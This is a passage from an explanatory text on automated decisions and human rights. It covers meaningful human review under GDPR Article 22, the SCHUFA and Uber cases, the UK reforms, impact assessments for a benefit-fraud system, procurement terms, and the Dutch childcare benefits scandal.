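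A European city that refuses housing claims would probably have to rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. If no statute authorises its fraud system, the refusals are lawful under that article only if the clerk's involvement is meaningful.

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. If a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the article does not apply, and the affected person loses the rights it provides. Someone whose file a reviewer merely clicked through is therefore worse off than someone openly refused by a machine, unless a regulator or court examines what the reviewer did.

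### When the score is the decision

Another problem with buying scores from outside is that the company that calculates a score and the company that acts on it can each say the other made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers made the decisions.

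The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The Court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The person would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the agency had calculated the score, while the agency, which did know, would have no duties under Article 22.

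How strongly a recipient draws on a score is a question of fact. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, whatever else is in the file, plainly draws strongly on it. A bank has a better case that its staff decide if it regularly lends to people with low scores after looking at their income. The wording of the bank's contract with the agency doesn't settle the question, and calling the score "advisory" is weak evidence that staff make the decision.

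The city's credit agency could fall under Article 22 by the same reasoning if a low identity score practically settles a housing claim, though the ruling concerned contracts and the city would be making a public-law decision. SCHUFA both built its model and scored the individual, but the developer of the fraud-flag software may never handle a claimant's data if the city runs the software on its own computers. In that case, the city answers for the flag as well as the refusal. The map should therefore record who calculates each score as well as who built the software.

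The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen Article 22 by turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to the trade news site PPC Land. It would also clarify that an organisation may decide by machine alone even where a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier to argue that automation is necessary for a contract. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, and Rijo, writing on 16 October, described the existing Article 22 as the law. Until the EU adopts a change, deployers have to meet the existing test.

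### The United Kingdom's version

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by machine without first qualifying for an exception, as long as they provide safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone applying that definition to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The safeguards in Article 22C allow the person to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

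These safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the machine's recommendation strongly influenced the outcome. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026; not the law professor who criticised a right to a human decision) argues that an older duty, to take reasonable steps to inform oneself, can fill part of the gap. The duty comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without their help. Lord Diplock concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps to inform himself.

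Applied to AI, the Tameside duty would require an official to ask about the system as well as the case. An official who relies heavily on a fraud flag would need some basis for thinking the flag is reliable and suited to the purpose. They would need to know more about the flag the more they rely on it.

The duty is easy to satisfy, however. Courts let the public authority choose its inquiries, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority depends on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. That is a sensible reading of the cases, but an authority might still satisfy the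 duty by reading its supplier's accuracy report. The duty binds only public bodies, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a private company.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The ride-hailing company Uber has faced proceedings both over token human involvement and over the absence of any. Drivers in the UK and Portugal went to court in Amsterdam after Uber closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, so the decisions fell under Article 22 even though employees had taken part in them.

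The other proceedings began in France in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and made public four days later.

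Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip they did not mean to complete. Low ratings also led to suspensions and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

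The Dutch authority's reasoning follows the wording of Article 22. The deactivations were solely automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention", as the French authority CNIL puts it in *Automated decisions* (2026). They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money on the platform. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. It accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations.

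Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports a slightly different statement, that Uber "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. The authority had not published its full decision when Kaamel commented on it, so outsiders could not compare the evidence on this point.

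If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, part of the finding is wrong, but the part about suspensions is unaffected. That the suspensions were short is a better argument for a smaller fine than for Uber having followed the rule, since a driver who depends on the app loses income from the first day. The figure of 126 covers one reason for deactivation in one year. It leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it can't show that few drivers were affected.

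The fine against Uber is the second largest under the GDPR, at about 1.85 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4 percent. The fine may be overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

The Dutch authority based the fine on finding no human involvement at all, so the fine is weak evidence for the shift Kaamel sees in the case, from asking whether a person is involved to asking whether the review is effective. The 2023 judgment and the authority's draft guidance of March 2025 are better evidence. Under the draft guidance, reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when a case calls for it.

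Letting drivers appeal afterwards doesn't turn the original suspension into a human decision. Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Job applicants may benefit from closer enforcement of existing rules, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

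### What the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The report concludes that existing law leaves people without protection or redress when AI harms them, partly because large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and those organisations are often less able to find the risks.

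The committee also concluded that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself to make the involvement meaningful. The reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. For example, a clerk who correctly concludes that a flag is wrong lacks that power if the software has no option for recording the disagreement.

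Independence is the hardest of these conditions to define, because decision support is meant to influence the person who receives it. A more workable reading of the committee's condition is that the reviewer should be able to use the evidence in the file to reach a different result, and should give the output only as much weight as its reliability deserves. The committee can't sensibly mean that the output should have no effect.

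The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for clearer law on when the data protection safeguards apply, and for stronger rules against the misuse of automated decisions. As long as "meaningful" is vague, a deployer can decide for itself that its reviewers' involvement is meaningful and withhold the safeguards in Article 22C, and the affected person may never learn enough to object.

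These points belong to a larger plan for an AI Bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The main ones are:

- heavier obligations for riskier systems, with prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights;
- due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk;
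- a duty to tell people when a system with significant effects on them is in use, and what it is for;
- bans on some practices, such as inferring people's emotions, and on very powerful systems that could cause widespread serious harm;
- a single independent regulator with power to impose penalties.

Due diligence along the supply chain would help with the housing case, where the developer may know far more about the fraud model than the city does. But these are recommendations that Parliament has not enacted. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 and had still not arrived three days later, when campaigners and academics sent the prime minister the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (Open Rights Group, 2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

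### Questions to ask about a reviewer

An assessor can turn the legal tests and the committee's conditions into questions about information, competence, authority, independence and time. The assessor should put these questions to the reviewers as well as their managers, for each point on the map where a person supposedly decides. A bad answer to any one of them makes the involvement doubtful, because a strength in one area may not make up for a weakness in another. For example, excellent training doesn't help a clerk who can't see the evidence.

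Before deciding, a reviewer needs to see the claimant's documents and account, the machine's output, and enough of the reasons for that output to check it against the claimant's evidence. An assessor can test this by looking at the reviewer's screen for a case that the machine got wrong and checking whether anything shown there would reveal the mistake. The housing clerk, who saw a flag with no reasons, would probably have missed such a mistake.

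To recognise an error, a reviewer must know the benefit rules and the ways this particular system fails. In Michigan, someone who did not know that the software averaged wages over a quarter could have found a false accusation convincing. Asking reviewers to describe a case that the system would get wrong is a useful check, because if none of them can, they don't know what to look for.

An assessor should check what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the system. Formal authority to disagree means little if agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a written justification and a manager's signature. If reviewers can only pass a case to another team, the assessor needs to find out whether anyone there decides it afresh. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or override an output, but an assessor should still ask for examples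 of people doing so.

One test is whether anything other than the evidence pushes the reviewer towards the machine's answer. A team may have a target for fraud savings, or its manager may have chosen the software. Sometimes the machine also selects which documents the reviewer sees, so the reviewer may follow the evidence faithfully and still have no independent view of the case.

The last question is how long the reviewer has, and here simple arithmetic can settle the matter before anyone studies how reviewers behave.

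### Four hundred files in a day

Suppose a reviewer has to decide 400 cases in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds per case, with no breaks. If a file takes ten minutes to read, the reviewer can read 48 files in a day. The other 352 people, or 88 percent, get a decision from someone who has not read their file.

If the reviewer skims the easy cases for just 30 seconds each, the number of files they can read in full in a day falls from 48 to 29. Reading all 400 in full would take almost 67 hours, so the office would need nine reviewers.

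Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* concludes from this sort of mismatch that human review in general can't keep pace with automated decisions, and that an organisation with enough staff to review every case faithfully would not need the automation. That goes too far, since a machine can still save work by gathering documents or checking sums, and some files take much less than ten minutes to review. A machine-written summary might cut the reading time to a minute, but it carries the risk that Satterthwaite saw for judges, so the assessor has to add it to the map as another output that affects the person.

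The figure of ten minutes per file should therefore come from measurement. An assessor can time experienced staff on a sample of files, without showing them the machine's recommendation, and multiply the average time by the daily caseload. If the total exceeds the hours available, the office can't truthfully claim that a person decides every case. It can hire more reviewers, send fewer cases through the system, or have its one reviewer read 48 files properly. In that last case, the other 352 decisions are automated. The office may make them only where the law allows, and must give the people affected the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. Someone also has to choose which 48 files the reviewer reads, and if the software does, the assessor needs to trace that filter too.

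## Assessing the harm to rights and deciding whether to use the system

Even if an office has enough reviewers to read every file, it may be wrong to use the software. To find out, it needs an *impact assessment*, a documented study of which rights the system may harm, how severe and likely the harm is, and what the office will do about it. Someone with the authority to reject the system then decides whether to use it.

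Suppose a regional benefit office handles one million claims for income support a year. Its director wants to screen them all for fraud with software that compares each claim with tax, bank and address records and flags suspicious ones for review. The software has two settings. Under the first, the office keeps paying a flagged claimant until a reviewer decides the case. Under the second, the office stops paying as soon as the claim is flagged, and a reviewer opens the file some weeks later.

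### What goes into an assessment

The assessors begin with the system's purpose and context. "Reducing fraud" is too vague to assess, but "finding claimants who have not declared a wage" is specific enough for the assessors to ask whether the software finds such people and whether a simpler check against payroll records would find them too. The context includes what happens when the software flags a claimant, who sees the flag and what claimants live on in the meantime. A map of the decision, like the one for the housing claim, shows much of this context.

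Next they list the rights at stake. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for the European Commission's research department, argues that this assessment does not cover everything. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports Mantelero's finding that, in practice, these assessments give little attention to rights other than data protection. At the benefit office, such an assessment might confirm that bank records are stored securely but never mention that a claimant could lose her home.

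The assessors also work out who could be harmed, including people missing from the system's data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nigeria ran a register for cash transfers that relied on automated benchmarks such as having a mobile phone and a bank account. These benchmarks may have excluded some people, and those without a phone or an account were probably among those who most needed the money.

Severity has three parts. *Scale* is how serious the harm is for a person who suffers it. A stopped payment is a nuisance to a claimant with savings but an emergency to one without, so the assessors have to consider the people it would hit hardest. *Scope* is how many people suffer the harm and for how long. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing AI, also has assessors consider what proportion of each group the harm reaches. If a system wrongly stops 2,000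 payments out of a million, the overall share is 0.2 percent, but if all 2,000 were going to a district with 8,000 claimants, a quarter of the claimants there have lost their income. *Reversibility* is how fully the office can return people to the position they were in before the harm, and how much effort that takes.

The likelihood of harm is usually harder to establish before launch. The supplier's tests, results from other offices and a trial on old claims all help, although old claims contain past investigators' mistakes.

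The assessors then choose measures. The Council of Europe ranks these in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them. The assessors rate the risk to each right again with the measures in place, and the director has to accept or refuse the risk that remains. A measure should lower a rating only as far as the evidence supports it. For example, a plan to have reviewers check every flag should not lower the rating if the office doesn't know how many wrong flags its reviewers catch.

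### Why severity comes before likelihood

Ordinary risk management often multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose the office scores a confusing letter as 1 and an eviction as 50. If half of all flagged claimants get a confusing letter and one in a hundred loses her home, both harms come to 0.5, and the office may fix the letters first because that is cheaper. An insurer can reason this way because it spreads losses over thousands of policies, but an evicted claimant bears the whole loss of her home, and clearer letters to other people don't help her.

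Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to repair if action were delayed. Severity is also easier to assess than probability before launch. The probability is often a guess, and the supplier has an interest in guessing low, but the office can ask people what a month without income does to them. Even a rare harm is almost certain to happen to somebody, because one in ten thousand of the office's claims is still about a hundred claims a year.

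Under the UN's rule of putting the most severe harms first, assessors can still use likelihood to discard harms with no plausible cause and to rank harms of similar severity. Otherwise, an office that took the rule literally would spend its whole budget on far-fetched disasters. The Council of Europe is less strict than the UN and asks teams to set priorities by severity and probability together.

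Averaging across rights causes a similar problem. If the software speeds up payment for most claimants, that benefit does not offset the harm to people it wrongly flags, because those whose payments stop gain nothing when others are paid faster. Even for a single person, better access to benefits does not make discrimination acceptable. An average can also hide the one result that should stop a project. For example, two rights rated low and one rated very high average out to "medium".

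Human rights law allows a state to limit many rights for a good enough reason. To justify searching bank records, for example, a government office would have to show that the search serves a legitimate aim, that it works, that nothing less intrusive would do, and that the gain is worth the intrusion. The office has to justify the limit on each right in words that a court can check, and it could avoid doing so if it averaged the harm across rights.

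### Rating the benefit office

Here is how an assessor might rate three rights under the two payment settings, on a scale of low, medium, high and very high.

| Right | Payment continues until a reviewer decides | Payment stops when the flag appears |
|---|---|---|
| Social security | Medium: a wrongly flagged claimant has to send documents, but keeps her income unless the reviewer makes a mistake too | Very high: every wrongly flagged claimant loses her income at once |
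| Equal treatment | High: some groups may face many more investigations than others | Very high: the same groups also go without money more often |
| Privacy | High: the software searches the tax and bank records of every claimant | High: the software searches the same records |

The rating for social security changes most, although the software and its errors are the same whether payment stops before or after a person reviews the case. Stopping payment before the review makes the harm more serious, because people on income support rarely have savings. The harm reaches everyone wrongly flagged, instead of only those whose cases the reviewer also gets wrong. It is harder to undo, since the office can pay the missed benefits later but cannot restore a lost tenancy. It is also more likely, because no one checks the flag before the payment stops.

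Human review does less for equal treatment. Suppose the model treats frequent changes of address as suspicious and so flags refugees more often. Even if reviewers cleared every innocent refugee, refugees as a group would still have been investigated more than other claimants. Reviewers also never see the fraud that the model missed in other groups. Review makes no difference to privacy, because the software has searched everyone's records before a reviewer opens any file. The office can lower the privacy rating only by collecting less data.

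Another assessor might rate privacy as very high, and the scale can't settle that disagreement. The scale is useful because it requires both assessors to give reasons that a third person can examine.

On these ratings, the office should reject the setting that stops payment first. It will then pay some fraudulent claimants for a few more weeks and won't recover all of the money, but a public body can absorb that loss far more easily than a family can go a month without income. The other setting still has two high ratings, for privacy and equal treatment. The office could bring privacy down to medium by searching bank records only after a payroll check has found a mismatch. It could also remove address changes from the model and test whether the model still flags refugees more often. If it does, equal treatment stays at high, regardless of what the office has written about fairness in its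 plan.

### Four methods compared

Several public bodies have published methods for this work. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, developed HUDERIA from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in London. The Dutch government introduced its Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment as one response to SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud that a Dutch court stopped in 2020. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Mantelero's note sets out a method for research projects that apply for EU funding.

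| Method | What the assessor has to do | Who must use it |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Ask whether AI suits the problem, analyse risk factors, then rate and reduce each harm in a way the team chooses | Nobody |
| Dutch assessment | Answer questions about purpose, data, algorithm and use, then justify each intrusion on a right | Written for Dutch government bodies; accounts differ on how far it binds |
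| Article 27 | Describe the use, the people affected, the risks, the human oversight and the response if harm occurs, then notify a regulator | Public bodies and private providers of public services for most listed high-risk uses; also deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| Commission research note | Rate each right on four levels without combining the ratings | Nobody by law, though ethics reviewers can ask research applicants for an assessment |

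HUDERIA is most useful before an office has bought anything. A team can use its "zero questions" to decide whether to build or use the system at all: whether existing tools would solve the problem with less risk, whether the data is good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the office has the staff and money to manage the risks. The team can return to these questions after planning its measures. HUDERIA's weakness is its flexibility. Users may change the order of its four elements or leave some out, and may combine severity and probability by any formula they like, so two offices could assess the same software and reach opposite results. The Council of Europe does not present its supporting materials as best practice or as minimum standards. States that join its treaty on AI must manage risks to human rights, but can use another method.

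The Dutch assessment is stricter about reasons. In its last part, the team works through the argument described above for limiting a right. The benefit office would have to explain why it needs a million people's bank records to find those who hid a wage. A UN report on buying AI, discussed below, describes the Dutch assessment as mandatory for any algorithm that supports decisions in the public or private sector. That is probably too broad, given the assessment's intended users.

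Article 27 has the most legal force, and deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. The benefit office would probably fall under it, as a public body using AI to decide whether people keep a benefit. It must finish the assessment before it first uses the system and update it when the facts change. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The office sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 also does not set a level of risk at which the office must abandon the system. Unless the AI Act bans the practice, an office could record a very high risk, describe measures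 to deal with it and still use the system.

Mantelero's Commission research note gives the clearest ratings, though it is not official EU guidance. For each right, the assessor weighs the likelihood of harm together with its scale, scope and reversibility, then chooses one of the four levels. The method produces no final number, so nobody can hide the result in an average. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority has released a free program that also rates each right on four levels. A four-level scale won't stop a team that wants its project to go ahead from rating a very high risk as "high" unless someone outside the team reads the reasons.

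An office in the EU could combine the four by asking the zero questions before it looks for a supplier, rating each right by Mantelero's method, justifying the intrusions as the Dutch assessment requires, and using the results to fill in the Article 27 questionnaire. But when the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, deployers and experts for a 2025 report, it found that many who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce the risks to rights systematically. A questionnaire helps them, but it also makes the assessment easier to fake. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to turn the assessment into a checklist "inherently dangerous".

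### Consulting the people affected

People can influence automated decisions as reviewers or, at an earlier stage, through consultation. Claimants who take part in the design may prevent a mistake in thousands of claims that reviewers would otherwise have to correct one at a time.

Claimants know things that the office and its supplier may not. Someone who has lived in shelters could explain why an honest person might have five addresses in a year. A seasonal worker could have told Michigan's unemployment agency what would happen if it averaged wages over a quarter. Such facts are much easier to act on while the office is still writing its requirements than after the supplier has built the model.

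Meaningful consultation requires much the same conditions as meaningful review. Participants need to know what the software does, what data it uses and what happens to a flagged claim. They need enough time, and some will need an interpreter, childcare or an independent adviser. The people who listen must also have the authority to change the design or drop it. If the office has already signed the contract and asks claimants only about the wording of the letter, their answers cannot affect who loses money.

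Existing rules make it easy to treat consultation as a formality. HUDERIA sets out a careful process in which assessors identify who is most at risk, reflect on what their own backgrounds may cause them to miss, and choose methods that suit the people they want to hear from. But it lets the project team decide whether to consult at all. For public-sector systems, the AI Act encourages deployers to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society, according to Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI*. Deployers can easily skip this step when a project is late.

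The UN report on buying AI describes an arrangement that is harder to ignore because it rests on a signed collective agreement. The food delivery company Just Eat signed the agreement in Spain in 2021. It gave workers rights to information about the company's algorithms and created a commission to supervise changes to them. The commission continues after launch, which matters because software changes. The same report mentions that IBM involved stakeholders in testing AI hiring tools and that the tools improved, but this is weak evidence that consultation makes systems more accurate, because the report gives no figures and its source is a submission from a foundation.

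Consultation has limits even when an office does it well. The people who attend may not represent those most afraid of the office. A majority of claimants might welcome a system that treats a minority badly, but their approval would not remove the minority's rights. An office may also have good reason to keep some details of fraud detection secret, though it can still say which records it searches and what happens after a flag.

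To check whether a consultation had an effect, an assessor can compare the design before and after it. The office should have a list of the objections, its answer to each, and the name of the person who decided. If claimants raised thirty objections and the design did not change, the office may have had good answers, and the assessor should ask to read them.

### Buying a system the office can control

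Most benefit offices buy their software, so the contract determines much of what they can do afterwards. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025, A/HRC/59/53) covers states and companies that use AI they did not develop. It draws on more than 75 written submissions, interviews and consultations.

The Working Group treats buying an AI system as a key opportunity for a state to prevent harm, but public buyers are often badly placed to use it. Only a few large companies develop AI, so a buyer may have little choice and may become dependent on one supplier. Suppliers know much more about their products than officials do, and officials have little time to question their claims. Some buyers also treat the risks as someone else's responsibility. When Spain's national football league was fined for allegedly failing to assess the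 data protection impact of biometric identification in stadiums, it replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

Some governments have written standard terms. The EU proposed model clauses for public buyers in 2023, and Chile has standard tender language that asks suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, extra data protection measures and analyses of bias. The Working Group recommends documentation of a system's capabilities, limits and data sources, along with independent oversight. It does not provide a ready-made contract, but the benefit office could turn its recommendations into terms such as these:

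- *Records.* The supplier documents what the software can and cannot do and where its training data came from. For every flag, the office keeps the data used, the version of the model and the reasons, and may show them to the claimant and to a court. The Working Group wants transparency to take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to rights is high.
- *Audit.* An independent auditor may test the software on real claims before launch, after each major update and whenever the office asks. The supplier must give notice before it retrains the model.
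- *Override.* Reviewers can cancel a flag without the supplier's permission, and the cancellation reaches the payment system as well as the screen. The office can also turn off automatic holds by itself.
- *Exit.* The office may suspend the software at once if it finds serious harm, and may end the contract without a penalty if the supplier cannot fix the fault. It keeps its data in a form that another system can read, and the supplier must help to correct past decisions even after the contract has ended.

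Much of the assessment's practical value depends on the exit clause. If ending the contract would cost the office three years' fees, the director will feel strong pressure to rate every new problem as tolerable.

A single office may lack the bargaining power to win these terms. The Working Group points out that states can use their leverage collectively, and a supplier will find it harder to refuse an audit clause when a group of cities insists on the same one. If no supplier will accept an audit, the office has learned something important about what it would be buying. Even good contract terms protect the claimant only if the office uses them, because she is usually not a party to the contract and cannot demand an audit herself.

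### Deciding not to use the system

When a risk remains too high after every reasonable measure, the office has to refuse the system or switch it off. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that states prohibit AI systems that cannot comply with human rights standards. It names mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and remote real-time facial recognition as uses that need international red lines. It also says that some automated decisions are undesirable even with human oversight, so an office cannot make every system acceptable by assigning a reviewer to it.

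A system can still be stopped after it has been paid for. The Danish municipality of Helsingør had bought Chromebooks and Google software for its primary schools, and in 2022 the country's data protection authority suspended their use because nobody had addressed the risk that personal data would go to Google. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model after a pilot.

Often the office does not know how high the risk is. The precautionary argument is that when a harm could be grave or irreversible and its likelihood is unknown, whoever wants to use the system should not do so until they can show that it is safe enough. Otherwise, the people it is used on may be harmed before anyone knows how risky it is. According to CADE, this reasoning is behind the UN human rights office's caution about AI in welfare, policing, border control and military use.

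The argument differs somewhat between these areas. In welfare, people depend on the money and cannot switch to another provider. In policing, a false match can lead to an arrest. A model that sends patrols to one neighbourhood also leads officers to record more crime there, which then seems to confirm the model's predictions. At a border, an official may return someone to a country where they face torture before any appeal takes place. A mistaken military strike kills people, which a later review cannot undo.

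Outsiders also have the least information about several of these uses. EU negotiators exempted police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database, and the Council of Europe's treaty has exemptions for national security and defence. Independent researchers therefore cannot supply the missing evidence, which strengthens the case for precaution.

The best objection is that waiting also hurts people. If the benefit office takes eight weeks to decide a claim by hand and software could approve simple claims in a day, every month of further study leaves thousands of families without money they are owed. Human officials also make mistakes and discriminate. A precautionary rule that applies only to the new system leaves out the harm caused by the old one.

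This objection is sound, so the assessors should rate the current process, including its delays and errors, on the same scale as the software. HUDERIA's "zero questions" already cover how existing processes compare and what extra risk AI would add. If the current process is rated very high for harm to the right to social security and the software is rated medium, not using the software would be the less cautious choice.

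But the objection supports some uses much better than others. Delay harms people who are waiting for money, so it is a reason to let software approve claims quickly. It is a poor reason to let software stop payments, because those claimants are already receiving them. A family whose payments are stopped by mistake can also lose its home, while the office may recover money it pays out by mistake. The office could therefore start by using the software for fast approvals and leave every refusal and suspension to a reviewer. It would need to check whether people with complicated claims wait longer than before, and the privacy risk would remain.

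The office can also gather evidence without putting anyone's income at risk. It can run the fraud model for several months without showing the flags to anyone who decides claims, then have experienced staff investigate a sample of flagged and unflagged cases. It can then try the model in one district before using it everywhere, which the Council of Europe counts as a way to reduce harm. Such trials work better for benefits decisions than for border control, where officials may never learn what happened to a person they wrongly sent away.

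Before launch, the director should write down which findings would end the project and who has the power to act on them. One such finding might be a large difference between groups that the supplier cannot correct within a month. Agreeing on a limit is much harder after the office has announced its savings. The office also needs enough trained investigators to go back to checking claims by hand. Without them, the director may be unable to switch the software off, even with the legal right to do so.

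## Explaining opaque outputs to reviewers and affected people

A contract can require a supplier to give a reason for every flag, but a reason like "the system found a high risk" is unhelpful because it applies to every flagged claim. The reasons that help depend on why people can't understand the output and on who is asking.

### Why people cannot find out the reasons

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret. The people who examine it may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or a machine learning model may combine so many inputs in such unfamiliar ways that even its engineers cannot follow how it reached a result.

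Secrecy is a choice, so a law, a contract or a court order can end it. But if a city publishes its fraud model's code, a claimant who can't read code still needs someone to explain it in ordinary words, and the city needs staff who can do that. Some models are too complex to understand even with disclosure and training. For those, the city has to choose a simpler model, approximate the complex one with explanation tools, test its behaviour from outside, or not use it for decisions that people must be able to contest.

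An office wastes money when it mistakes a supplier's secrecy for a technical problem. If it buys explanation software because the supplier won't reveal the formula, it gets an estimate of what the supplier could have told it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefits, began using a "risk classification model" in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on official investigations to reconstruct how it worked. The developers derived several dozen risk factors by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. An application received points for each factor it met, and the total was its risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label them fraudulent. The system also had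 a self-learning part that changed how it scored applications without anyone programming the change.

One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected that distinction, which seems unlikely to matter to someone whose score went up.

The civil servant received no information about why an application had scored high. They couldn't see that citizenship had added points, so nothing prompted them to object. They knew only that the computer had flagged the family as suspicious, and had to find out for themselves what might be wrong.

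Parents knew even less. The tax authorities suspended their benefits and asked for more evidence, but often would not say what was missing or which information they thought was false. If a signature was missing or parents paid their own contribution late, the authorities could demand immediate payment of large sums. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. People with an immigrant background or a low income were hit hardest.

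The Dutch data protection authority investigated the use of nationality and in July 2020 found it unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee called the injustice to the families unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The cabinet also admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality.

Better explanations would not have prevented the whole scandal. Amnesty attributes it to harsh rules and rigid readings of the law as well as to the model. The tax authorities also had an incentive to find fraud, because they had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud operation. A civil servant who knew exactly why a file had scored high would still have worked under those rules. But the citizenship factor could hardly have lasted for years if it had appeared on every reviewer's screen.

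Although Amnesty calls the model a black box, a score made by adding up points is about the easiest kind to explain, and the system could probably have listed the factors that contributed most to each total. If so, much of the opacity came from the authorities' decision not to show anyone that list, though the self-learning part would have made it harder to explain why a factor had the weight it did.

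The problem continued after the cabinet fell. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the data protection authority's view that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

### What reviewers, affected people and auditors need

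A reviewer such as the Dutch civil servant needs to know which facts raised the score, where each fact came from, and how often high scores have been wrong.

An affected person needs to know which of her data the office used, how they led to the result, and what she could correct or prove. The explanation needs to be in plain language and reach her early enough to reply, but it usually doesn't need to include the formula.

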